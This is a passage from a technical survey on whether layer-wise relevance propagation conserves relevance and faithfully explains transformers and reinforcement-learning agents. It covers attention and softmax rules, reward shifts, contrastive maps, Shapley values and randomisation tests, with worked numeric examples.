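The 3.18 points missing from the last row are relevance that Achtibat and colleagues deliberately assign to a bias in the softmax. A softmax over N zeros returns 1/N for each, so it behaves as if it had a built-in bias. They count the relevance assigned to this bias as preserved, as Bach and colleagues did for ordinary biases. They also report that most earlier rules that forced strict conservation through the softmax could become numerically unstable. Their position is consistent, but the input relevance still does not sum to the output, and the shortfall varies between inputs.

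Holding the attention weights fixed also means that the query gets no relevance for its effect on the output. If the query in the example were zero, both frames would have a weight of 0.5 and the output would be 6 instead of 8, so the query accounts for 2 points. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about this kind of disagreement between LRP and removal tests. In an agent, the query might come from a red door that makes the network look up whether the agent has picked up a red key. The door would get no relevance for prompting that lookup, just as the moneybag got none for opening the gate.

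### What the measurements show

Ali and colleagues compared the output score with the summed relevance in two transformers, one that classified film reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits. When they held the attention weights and standard deviations constant, the sum nearly matched the score, and the small differences probably came from biases. When they used gradient times input, the sum for the digit model was almost inversely related to the score.

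The figures from *HiLRP* given earlier, 0.82 of the relevance kept with fixed attention weights and 0.29 with the softmax rule, are consistent with this. On one standard vision transformer, however, the softmax rule located the object better, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large.

Test results on language models are just as mixed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested explanations of how models choose between a singular and a plural verb, which should depend on the sentence's subject. The table shows how often the explanations ranked the subject among the two most relevant tokens.

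| Model | Attention weights fixed | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 75% | 89% |

The paper has no explanation for the difference between model families. OpenVLA builds on Llama 2, which resembles the models on which AttnLRP did best, but those models were choosing a verb, a very different task from moving a robot arm.

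The rule for normalisation may matter more than the rule for attention. Ali and colleagues tested the two separately by revealing the most relevant words of a film review first and averaging the probability of the correct class. On one set of reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing only the standard deviations raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. Most of the gain also came from the normalisation rule on the other eight datasets.

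### Relevance that goes to positions

Attention does not account for the order of tokens, so many transformers add a position embedding, a learned vector for each position, to each token's own vector. If a token contributes 3 to an activation and its position contributes 1, LRP-0 divides a relevance of 4 into 3 for the token and 1 for the position, and a map that shows only the token's share sums to 3 instead of 4.

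*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of relevance that goes to position embeddings in three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. The share was 16.75% in the smallest model, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest. Ali and colleagues avoided this loss in their conservation test by counting the sum of the token and position embeddings as the input.

A position embedding doesn't depend on the screen's contents, so it is effectively a bias that differs between positions. One can report its relevance separately or, as Bakish and colleagues do, add it to the relevance of the token at that position. The combined map can show that a patch matters partly because of its position, which could be useful in a game where the paddle always moves along the bottom row. But it can also give a black patch relevance for its position alone.

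Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys in every attention layer. The rotation affects only the matching scores, so no relevance goes to positions if the attention weights are fixed. Under AttnLRP, some relevance does go to positions. Bakish and colleagues collect it layer by layer and prove that the total is conserved, but the proof depends on the other rules conserving relevance, and the softmax rule does not. Their final map also keeps only positive relevance, so it may not sum to the output.

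### Transformer policies

These measurements come from image, text and graph models. As with plain Q-networks, no published study appears to report the summed relevance for agents with attention or layer normalisation, so it is unknown whether the figures apply to these agents.

The rules should carry over to agents, which use the same operations. *HiLRP* sorts the operations in vision transformers into four types: weighted sums, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. If the rule for each type conserves relevance, so does any network built from these operations. Every operation in the table of agents at the start of this section fits one of these types, except the activation functions and max pooling, which already have rules that conserve relevance.

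GTrXL needs some extra care. In place of each skip connection it computes

y = (1 − z)·x + z·h,

where x is the block's input, h is a new value computed from the block's input and output, and the gate z lies between 0 and 1. If one holds z fixed, this is a weighted sum. With x = 4, h = 0.8 and z = 0.25, the output of 3.2 divides into 3 for the input and 0.2 for the new value. The gate that set these proportions gets nothing.

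GTrXL also attends to stored activations from earlier steps, without passing gradients back to those steps. The relevance of these activations therefore has to be counted as a separate term in the total, like that of an LSTM's carried-over state.

Decision Transformer takes the desired return as an input, along with states, past actions and time steps. A relevance map that conserves the value of a motor command divides that value among all these inputs. A map of the screen alone would leave out the relevance assigned to the other inputs, even if every rule conserved relevance.

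Before measuring such a policy's real gap, a researcher can check the LRP code by setting all biases to zero, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* suggests. The policy would no longer act sensibly, but with attention weights, gates and standard deviations held fixed, the relevance of all inputs, positions and stored activations should sum to the starting score. Any new difference that appears when the biases are restored is the relevance they absorb. The test is meaningless if a final step rescales the map to the right total, which the same paper notes some earlier methods for transformers do to enforce conservation.

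## Does a conserved action value explain the choice of action?

A conserved action value explains little of the choice when the actions have similar values. An agent picks an action because its Q-value is higher than the other actions' Q-values, but a conserving map divides up the whole Q-value, including the part that all the actions share. Suppose moving left has a Q-value of 50.2 and moving right has 50. The map for moving left sums to 50.2, but only 0.2 of that separates it from moving right. The other 50 points explain why the state is good for the agent whichever way it moves.

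### A reward that changes every value and no decision

Suppose the designer of an endless task adds 1 to the reward at every step, and the discount is 0.99. Every Q-value then rises by

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Moving left is now worth 150.2 and moving right 150, so the agent still moves left. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) proves the general rule that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises all state values and Q-values by c and leaves every advantage unchanged.

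This works only if the task never ends. If a game ends after n more steps, the extra reward is worth 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 9.6 points for 10 steps and 63.4 points for 100. Actions that prolong the game therefore gain more than others, and the agent may choose differently.

Whether the relevance map changes depends on where the network stores the extra 100 points. For example, suppose a single layer has two inputs, a ball pixel and a wall pixel, both equal to 1. The ball contributes 30.2 to the value of moving left and 30 to the value of moving right, and the wall contributes 20 to both. The table shows the map for moving left.

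| Where the 100 points are | Rule | Ball | Wall | Pixel total | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not added | LRP-0 | 30.2 | 20 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Output bias | LRP-0 | 30.2 | 20 | 50.2 | 150.2 |
| Output bias | z⁺ without biases | 90.4 | 59.8 | 150.2 | 150.2 |
| Weight of the wall pixel | either | 30.2 | 120 | 150.2 | 150.2 |

If the wall is always visible, the agents in the last three rows have the same Q-values and behave the same way on every screen. Only the map with a conservation gap of 100 is the same as before the reward changed. Conserving the total means assigning the extra points to pixels, so the other two maps either inflate every pixel's relevance or make the wall look like the main reason for the forecast.

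In a trained network, the weights will probably absorb most of the shift. Plain gradient descent adjusts each output weight in proportion to its neuron's activation, and it treats the bias as the weight of a neuron whose activation is always 1. If 99 hidden neurons also stayed at an activation of 1 and the lower layers were fixed, the bias would absorb only 1 point of a 100-point shift.

An agent can learn to act well without absolute state values. Höftmann and colleagues trained a critic that outputs only the difference between the values of two states, and combined it with PPO. The resulting agent's final scores were higher than standard PPO's in 30 of 49 Atari games, although in Centipede the score fell from 4,386 to 1,226. The critic encodes both screens, subtracts one encoding from the other and takes a weighted sum without a bias, so a constant added to all state values cancels out.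 A relevance map that conserves this output would explain why one state is better than another, but explaining a decision requires comparing actions within the same state.

### Choosing a reference value

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* recommends explaining f(x) − ỹ instead of f(x), where ỹ is a reference value that the user chooses. Its main example is an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. If ỹ is zero, the bidders are about equally responsible for the price. But if the seller values the item at 1,000 and ỹ is set to that value, the explanation is of the 100 profit, to which only the first bidder contributed.

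Subtracting 1,000 from the network's output changes only the output bias, so the LRP map stays essentially the same and leaves the 1,000 unexplained. The paper therefore rewrites the last two layers of the network. It caps each hidden activation at a common value, chosen so that the output equals f(x) − ỹ. Large activations, which usually represent coarse effects, are reduced the most.

In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half their difference, which is 1,000 + 100. The z⁺ rule assigns 650 to the first bidder and 450 to the second. If the sum and the difference are each capped at 100, the output is 50 + 50 = 100, and the rule assigns 77.5 and 22.5. The first bidder's share rises from 59% to 77.5%, which is better but still less than the whole profit.

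On five small datasets, with Shapley values (described below) as the standard, rewriting the layers gave an error more than 22% lower than rescaling the original map did. Training a copy of the network to predict f(x) − ỹ also reduced the error, by 17%, but the paper warns that such a copy may reach its predictions differently and so hide faults in the original. In a Q-network, the rewriting depends on the output weights, so each action needs its own rewriting.

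Several reference values make sense for an action value. LRP uses zero by default. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* classes LRP as a method with an implicit baseline, unlike integrated gradients, where the user picks the baseline. A relevance map measured from zero is useful if zero means something in the game, such as scoring no more points.

If the state value is the reference, the map sums to the action's advantage. This works for a policy that chooses at random, like the one in the falling-ball game, where moving left had an advantage of 4.5. But if an agent always takes the best action, the state value equals that action's Q-value, so the chosen action has an advantage of zero and there is no relevance to distribute.

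Subtracting the average of all the Q-values, as the dueling network does, avoids this problem, but one action with a very low Q-value can dominate the average. If a third action had a Q-value of −100, the average would be 0.07. The Q-value for moving left would exceed it by 50.13, and nearly all of that difference would explain why the agent avoided the third action.

The Q-value of the second-best action is usually the most informative reference for explaining a choice. In the example, subtracting it leaves 0.2, the gap between moving left and the next-best action. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a gradient method for image classifiers, can use as its reference the score of a single rival class, the average of the rivals' scores, or a smooth maximum that gives the highest rival score the most weight. For rival actions with Q-values of 50 and −100, the smooth maximum is 50, so it automatically selects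 the second-best action.

### Explaining the difference between two actions

The Q-value of another action depends on the screen, unlike a fixed number, so subtracting it can cancel evidence that the two actions share. The difference Q(a) − Q(b), like the difference between two logits, is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so LRP can start from it. Under LRP-0, a hidden neuron with activation hⱼ and weights wⱼₐ and wⱼᵦ for the two actions receives hⱼwⱼₐ − hⱼwⱼᵦ, which is its relevance for action a minus its relevance for action b. Every layer below passes on relevance in fixed fractions that don't depend on the starting score, so the map for the difference equals the map for a minus the map for b at every pixel.

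This fails under z⁺, because the set of positive contributions changes. Suppose three hidden neurons contribute to the two actions as follows, with no biases:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to moving left | 40 | 15.2 | −5 | 50.2 |
| Contribution to moving right | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| LRP-0, either way | 0 | 10.2 | −10 | 0.2 |
| z⁺ map for left minus z⁺ map for right | −3.62 | 8.82 | −5 | 0.2 |
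| z⁺ started from the difference | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

All three explanations conserve the margin of 0.2. LRP-0 correctly assigns no relevance to the first neuron, which contributes equally to both Q-values. Subtracting the two z⁺ maps wrongly assigns that neuron relevance for moving right, and adding a constant to both Q-values through the biases would enlarge this error, as it did for logits. Starting z⁺ from the difference avoids the error but leaves out the third neuron, which almost reversed the decision.

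The discrepancy arises entirely in the last layer. The z⁺ rule also passes on fixed fractions of the relevance in the lower layers, so one can use LRP-0 for the output layer and z⁺ below it, and the difference between two actions' maps will still match the map of the difference in their values. One backward pass per action is then enough to compare any pair of actions.

Image-classification researchers have studied such contrasts for longer. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP maps, mostly made with the z⁺ rule, were almost identical for different classes in three standard classifiers, even when the classes were chosen at random. Their remedy, contrastive LRP, propagates the same starting score back a second time through the outputs of all the other classes, subtracts the resulting map from the first, and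 sets negative values to zero.

Contrastive LRP does not conserve the margin between two outputs. The maps for the two outputs start from the same score, so their difference sums to zero before the method removes the negative values. In the three-neuron example, the map for moving right would also start from 50.2, and the differences would be −3.78, 8.80 and −5.02. If each neuron responded to a separate part of the screen, the final map would sum to 8.80, although the margin is 0.2. The map can still show where the evidence for moving left is, but its values are not shares of anything the agent predicted.

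Treating all the alternatives equally can also put the relevance on the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example of this, in which equal penalties from two other classes reduce the correct neuron's relevance to zero. For an agent with 18 possible moves, equal weights would let the 16 lower-ranked moves together outweigh the second-best one.

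A contrastive map also doesn't show how much evidence the two actions shared. An object with a score of zero may have contributed nothing to either action, or it may have contributed equally to both, as the first neuron did with 40 points each. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) addresses this for image classifiers by splitting each contribution into support for the chosen class and suppression of the rival. For the second neuron, the split would be 15.2 points for supporting a move left and −5 for supporting a move right.

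### Measuring the choice by removing objects

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem of shared value with a chess position. The engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes all of White's moves much worse. Methods that measure the change in the state value or in the chosen move's Q-value therefore mark the white queen as important.

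Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. It then removes a piece, or blurs part of the screen in an Atari game, and measures the fall Δp in the chosen action's probability. A second term, K, measures how little the removal changes the relative values of the other actions. It is 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms,

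S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either term is low.

Suppose moving left has a Q-value of 50.2 and the only other action has a Q-value of 50. The softmax probability of moving left is then 0.55. Removing an object that lowers both values by 30 leaves this probability unchanged, so the object scores zero. Removing an object that lowers the value of moving left by 1, and leaves the other value unchanged, reduces the probability by 0.24, to 0.31. K is 1 because there is only one other action, and the object scores 0.39.

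Adding 100 to every Q-value doesn't change the SARFA scores, wherever the network stores the 100, but changing the units of reward does. If all rewards were ten times larger, the agent would make the same choices, but the second object would score 0.94 instead of 0.39. The scores rank the objects, but they can't be added up to get the joint effect of several objects.

Forty chess players tested the maps by solving fifteen puzzles. They solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with a SARFA map, and 41% and 25% with maps from two older methods. The maps explained the moves of a very strong engine, so players could use them as hints. The result shows that SARFA picks out pieces that matter to the tactic, but it is weaker evidence about how the engine chose its moves.

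### State value and action value in one output

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each output of a Q-network mixes the value of the state with the value of the action, and that studies of such agents often ignore this. They therefore scored every map twice. Starting from a completely covered screen, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, most relevant first, and recorded how quickly the Q-value recovered, to test whether the map highlighted the pixels that matter to the state value. They also recorded how quickly the advantage recovered, to test the same for the action value.

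The study compared five methods on DQN agents for four games, with 1,000 screens per game. It did not test LRP. The table shows results for SARFA and for occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures the chosen action's Q-value. The study used black pixels to cover the screen. Higher scores are better.

| Game | Q-value, occlusion | Q-value, SARFA | Advantage, occlusion | Advantage, SARFA |
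|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Occlusion did better on the Q-value in every game, and SARFA did better on the advantage. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the game's score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The displayed score is a good guide to how well the game is going, but it is the same whichever action the agent takes.

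When random noise covered the screen instead of black, both methods did poorly unless they also used a different covering to make their maps. The distinction between the two values is still likely to matter for LRP, because a map that conserves the Q-value has to include the state's share of it.

### Shapley values and their own total

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. To explain a prediction, the input features are treated as the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. The values always sum to the output with every feature known minus the output with none known, so their total is also conserved, but relative to an explicit reference value.

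*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) judged earlier uses of Shapley values on agents to be incorrect or incomplete. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) extend that work in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* and distinguish three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, the resulting return, and a prediction of that return.

In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right, although the route to the left is equally long. At a second junction, the sign points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. At the first junction, the Shapley values are:

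| What is explained | With the sign | Without it | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return from the car's behaviour | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each row conserves its own total, but the sign's contribution differs between rows. It is positive for the choice of action, because the sign determines which way the car turns. It is zero for the return, because both routes are equally long. It is negative for the prediction, because the sign reveals that the car is at the junction further from its destination.

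An LRP map of a value network belongs with the last row. Beechey and colleagues warn that people misunderstand an agent if they use such an explanation to account for its behaviour. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square has a Shapley value of zero, even when the agent must block a line at once or lose. An accurate Q-network would also give the blocking move a value of 0. If a loss counts as −1, the difference between blocking and any other move is 1, which a contrastive map could explain.

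Shapley values handle the reward shift better than LRP does. Adding 100 to every Q-value raises the output by 100 both when all features are known and when none are, so the Shapley values stay the same wherever the network stores the 100. As under LRP-0, the Shapley values for Q(a) − Q(b) equal those for Q(a) minus those for Q(b). But the Shapley values for a single Q-value still combine the value of the state with the effect of the action, so explaining the choice of action still requires choosing what to compare it with.

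One of their two drawbacks is that the result depends on what it means for a feature to be unknown. Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. Under this definition, the distance gets half the credit for the right turn even if the car's policy uses only the direction, because in this example the distance reveals which way the sign points. LRP would assign no relevance to an input with zero weight under any rule that divides relevance according to the inputs' contributions.

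The other drawback is the amount of computation. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets to evaluate, which is 65,536 for a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper and too many to compute for the pixels of an Atari screen. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces a faster approximation. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

### When the whole value is worth explaining

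The full Q-value is the right thing to explain when checking whether a critic's predictions rest on sensible evidence, because a contrast between actions removes much of that evidence. Suppose the first neuron in the earlier example responds only to the score display. It supplies 40 of the 50.2 points for moving left, but its contrastive relevance is zero. Only the full map would show that the critic relies mostly on the score display.

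The Minesweeper example in Beechey and colleagues shows that explaining an agent's predictions can be informative. Opened squares raised the predicted return and unopened squares lowered it, which makes sense because unopened squares leave more doubt about where the mines are. The explanation of the agent's behaviour instead highlighted a single number that located the second mine. A developer would need the explanation of predictions to check the predicted return and the explanation of behaviour to check the move.

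Errors in the state value can also change decisions at an earlier step, because Q-learning updates each action from the value of the next state. If the critic overestimates every action in a state by 30 points, the choice in that state doesn't change. But at a discount of 0.99, the action that leads to that state gains 29.7 points, far more than the margin of 0.2 between moving left and moving right. A full map of the overestimated state could show which objects the 30 points came from, but a contrastive map would not show the error.

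## Does keeping the total make a relevance map faithful?

Keeping the total does not make a relevance map faithful, because conservation is only one equation. A map of the Atari network's input has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 values. We can choose any values for 28,223 of them and then set the last so that the map sums to the Q-value.

Dividing a Q-value of 9 equally among the pixels conserves the total, but it gives every pixel about 0.0003 points whatever the screen shows. Filling the map with random numbers and rescaling them to sum to 9 also conserves the total, as does giving all 9 points to one pixel, as in the earlier example. Requiring conservation at every layer is only slightly stricter. If every neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs, each layer keeps the total, but the map depends only on the Q-value and on how the layers are connected, so an untrained network with the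 same layers and Q-value would produce the same map.

### Removal effects need not add up

A faithful map has to match how the output changes when the input changes. LRP-0 does this exactly in a linear network without biases. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* notes that each input's relevance in such a network equals the fall in the output when that input is set to zero.

In a network with ReLUs, sometimes no set of relevance shares can match the effects of setting inputs to zero. The two-input network used earlier to compare propagation rules has a Q-value of 4 for the input (1, 2). Setting the first input to zero lowers Q by 1, setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, and setting both to zero lowers it by 3. The first two results require shares of 1 and 5, but these add up to 6, not 3. The same problem limits every method that assigns one number to each input, whether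 or not the numbers sum to Q. A map can only approximate the network's behaviour, and how well it does depends on which changes to the input are considered.

### Positive shares and the later layers

Most LRP studies of game-playing agents use the z⁺ rule, whose maps approach one fixed pattern after many layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) measures how quickly this happens.

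Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. One action's relevance starts entirely at the first neuron, and another action's starts entirely at the second.

| Layers passed | First action's relevance | Second action's relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
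| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

Both totals stay at exactly 1, but after three layers the two maps are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron sent 3 times its relevance straight down and −2 times to the other neuron, the total would still be 1, but the difference between the two actions' maps would grow fivefold at each layer. LRP-0 allows negative shares, and it did not converge in Sixt and colleagues' experiments.

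They tested the theory on two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. For the large classifiers, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. On a scale where identical maps score 1, z⁺ scored very close to 1, while methods that do not converge scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The small network is only one layer deeper than the Atari network. They started z⁺ there from pairs of random relevance values, and by the first layer the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999, where 1 means identical patterns. They computed this similarity separately at each position in the convolutional layers, so the maps could still differ in how much relevance each part of the image received.

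In VGG-16, using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers made the maps respond to changes in the later layers, but mainly by moving relevance between broad regions. That may be enough to tell whether an agent relies on the ball or the score display, but not which details of the ball matter.

For an agent, convergence means that the maps for moving left and moving right can look the same even though each conserves its own Q-value. Huber, Weitz and co-workers found that argmax maps of Pac-Man agents depended too little on the fully connected layers, which suggests that this happens in practice. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing the input information that the network uses, not as scores for the inputs. If so, a map could mark the right pixels even if its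 values were not meaningful shares of the Q-value.

### Are randomisation tests fair?

Sixt and colleagues also ran a randomisation test like the one on the Pac-Man agents, replacing trained weights with random ones from the output layer down. Maps made with z⁺ stayed nearly the same even with random weights in some convolutional layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using this randomisation test to rank methods. The group includes several of LRP's inventors. On three image classifiers, several versions of LRP did worse on the test than gradient maps. But when the researchers blurred each map's most relevant patches in 1,000 images, the LRP maps were much better at identifying patches that mattered to the prediction.

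They give several reasons for the conflict. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise, so a method that returned random numbers would score almost perfectly. Randomising the top of a network also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of empty lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave the patch blank before and after randomisation.

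Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential under random weights. A group of neurons has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing an equally large group whose activations are ten times as large, according to a theorem in the paper. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

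Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the trained weights. Part of the original criticism also still holds after their reply, because z⁺ maps for two classes in the same trained network were almost identical, and that comparison involves no random weights. Binder and colleagues' example LRP maps use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, where z⁺ loses the most information. Both groups can therefore be right, because mixed rules can give useful maps even if z⁺ throughout the network is a poor choice for comparing actions.

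### What a conserved share leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise an objection about conservation itself. They study methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs sum to the output minus the average output for some baseline inputs. It is linear if it treats each input separately whenever the network is a sum of one-input functions.

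Bilodeau and colleagues proved that knowing only an input's share cannot guarantee better than a guess about whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the output. This holds if the network could be any of a reasonably flexible class of functions, because for every possible share and every possible behaviour near the current input, some network in that class has both.

Two networks with a single input show the problem:

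Q₁ = 3x
Q₂ = 6 ReLU(x) − 9 ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 both Q-values are 9, and at x = 0 both are 0, so a complete method with zero as the baseline must give x a share of 9 in both networks. The z⁺ rule without biases also gives 9 in both. But raising x slightly from 3 raises Q₁ and lowers Q₂. LRP-0 with biases in the denominators gives 9 for the first network and −9 for the second, where the other 18 points go to a bias. This map of the second network doesn't conserve the total, but it is the only one of the three with the correct sign for Q₂.

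The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems on average. For a simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the share is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing, so giving up conservation doesn't reliably solve the problem.

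The theorem does not apply directly to LRP, whose shares depend on how a network computes its output and not only on the output. It also does not cover changes large enough to reach the baseline, such as removing an object completely. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, which is easy for an agent in a simulator.

### Removing one word at a time

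*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares LRP with leave-one-out tests, which remove one input at a time and record the change in the output. The paper first shows that AttnLRP's equal split of products depends on the order of multiplication. Suppose the output is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Order of calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
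| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Both maps conserve the total, but each assigns the most relevance to a different input. Setting any of the three inputs to zero lowers the output by 24. The same problem appeared in two small digit classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and almost none with the leave-one-out results.

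The paper then tests BERT, a language model, on two sets of film reviews. One measure is the correlation between each word's relevance and the effect of removing that word alone. The other is the difference between the results of removing many words in succession from the least relevant up and from the most relevant down. A larger difference means the map better separates important words from unimportant ones.

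| Reviews | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Difference when removing many words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (SST) | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| | Attention weights fixed | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| | Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 |
| Long (IMDB) | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| | Attention weights fixed | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| | Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 3.14 |

LRP's clear divergence from leave-one-out does not prove that LRP is the worse guide. On the long reviews, both LRP variants separated the words about twice as well as leave-one-out did, probably because a long review repeats its verdict, so removing one word changes little even if the words matter together. Games have the same kind of redundancy. Removing one of many aliens from Space Invaders may hardly change the Q-value, although removing all of them would change it.

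Neither measure depends on the total. Halving every relevance value would halve the total but leave the correlation and the order in which words are removed unchanged. A test of location doesn't depend on the total either. *HiLRP* found maps that summed to zero but still marked the right object.

### Changing the game

Covering or blurring pixels can produce screens that the game would never show. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead changed the state of the game and let it draw the new screen. They also reviewed 46 claims based on saliency maps, the general name for maps of which pixels matter, and found that researchers had tested three of them, the 7% mentioned earlier.

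Their experiments used A2C agents and three types of map, none of them LRP. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for tunnels. If it does, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the ball, the paddle and the bricks together did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. The rise in tunnel relevance that Lapuschkin and co-workers measured with LRP should be tested in the same way.

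In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the display at intervals, filled it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The highlighting barely changed, but the agent's play got worse by different amounts. Changes in the highlighting correlated with changes in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly highlighted the score display as something that affected the agent, but they did not show which changes to it would do the most harm.

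A third claim, based on watching the maps, was that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. They tested only two games and one training algorithm. Still, inferring a strategy from a highlighted object requires the same step with an LRP map, and conservation does not justify that step.

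### An attention profile, step by step

Beylier and colleagues call an object's share of the relevance "attention", although their networks have no attention layers. They compute the attention profiles of their four types of agent as follows:

1. Collect 50 inputs in which every object is visible and no objects overlap, and label the pixels of each object.
2. Run LRP from the output to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons.
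3. Keep the smallest set of neurons that holds at least 90% of the relevance.
4. For each of these neurons, start a new LRP pass with a relevance of 1 at that neuron and 0 at the others. Add up the relevance that reaches each object.
5. Multiply these sums by the neuron's relevance from step 2, add them over the neurons and average the result over the 50 inputs.

For the games, they use z⁺ in every layer except the first, where they use the w² rule. In a small example, the output is 10 and four hidden neurons share it:

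| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Share to ball | Share to bricks | Share to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 3 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Third | 1.2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fourth | 0.8 | dropped | dropped | dropped |

The ball receives 3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.9 points, the bricks receive 3.46 and the rest of the screen receives 1.84. These sum to 9.2, so the profile has a gap of 0.8 by design. If the fourth neuron responded only to bricks, including it would raise their relevance to 4.26, which is more than the ball's.

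Dropping up to a tenth of the relevance can therefore reverse the ranking of two objects only if their shares are close. With z⁺ and a positive output, an object with 60% of the remaining relevance would have between 54% and 64% of the full amount. For an object with 20%, the range is 18% to 28%.

### Bricks that change colour

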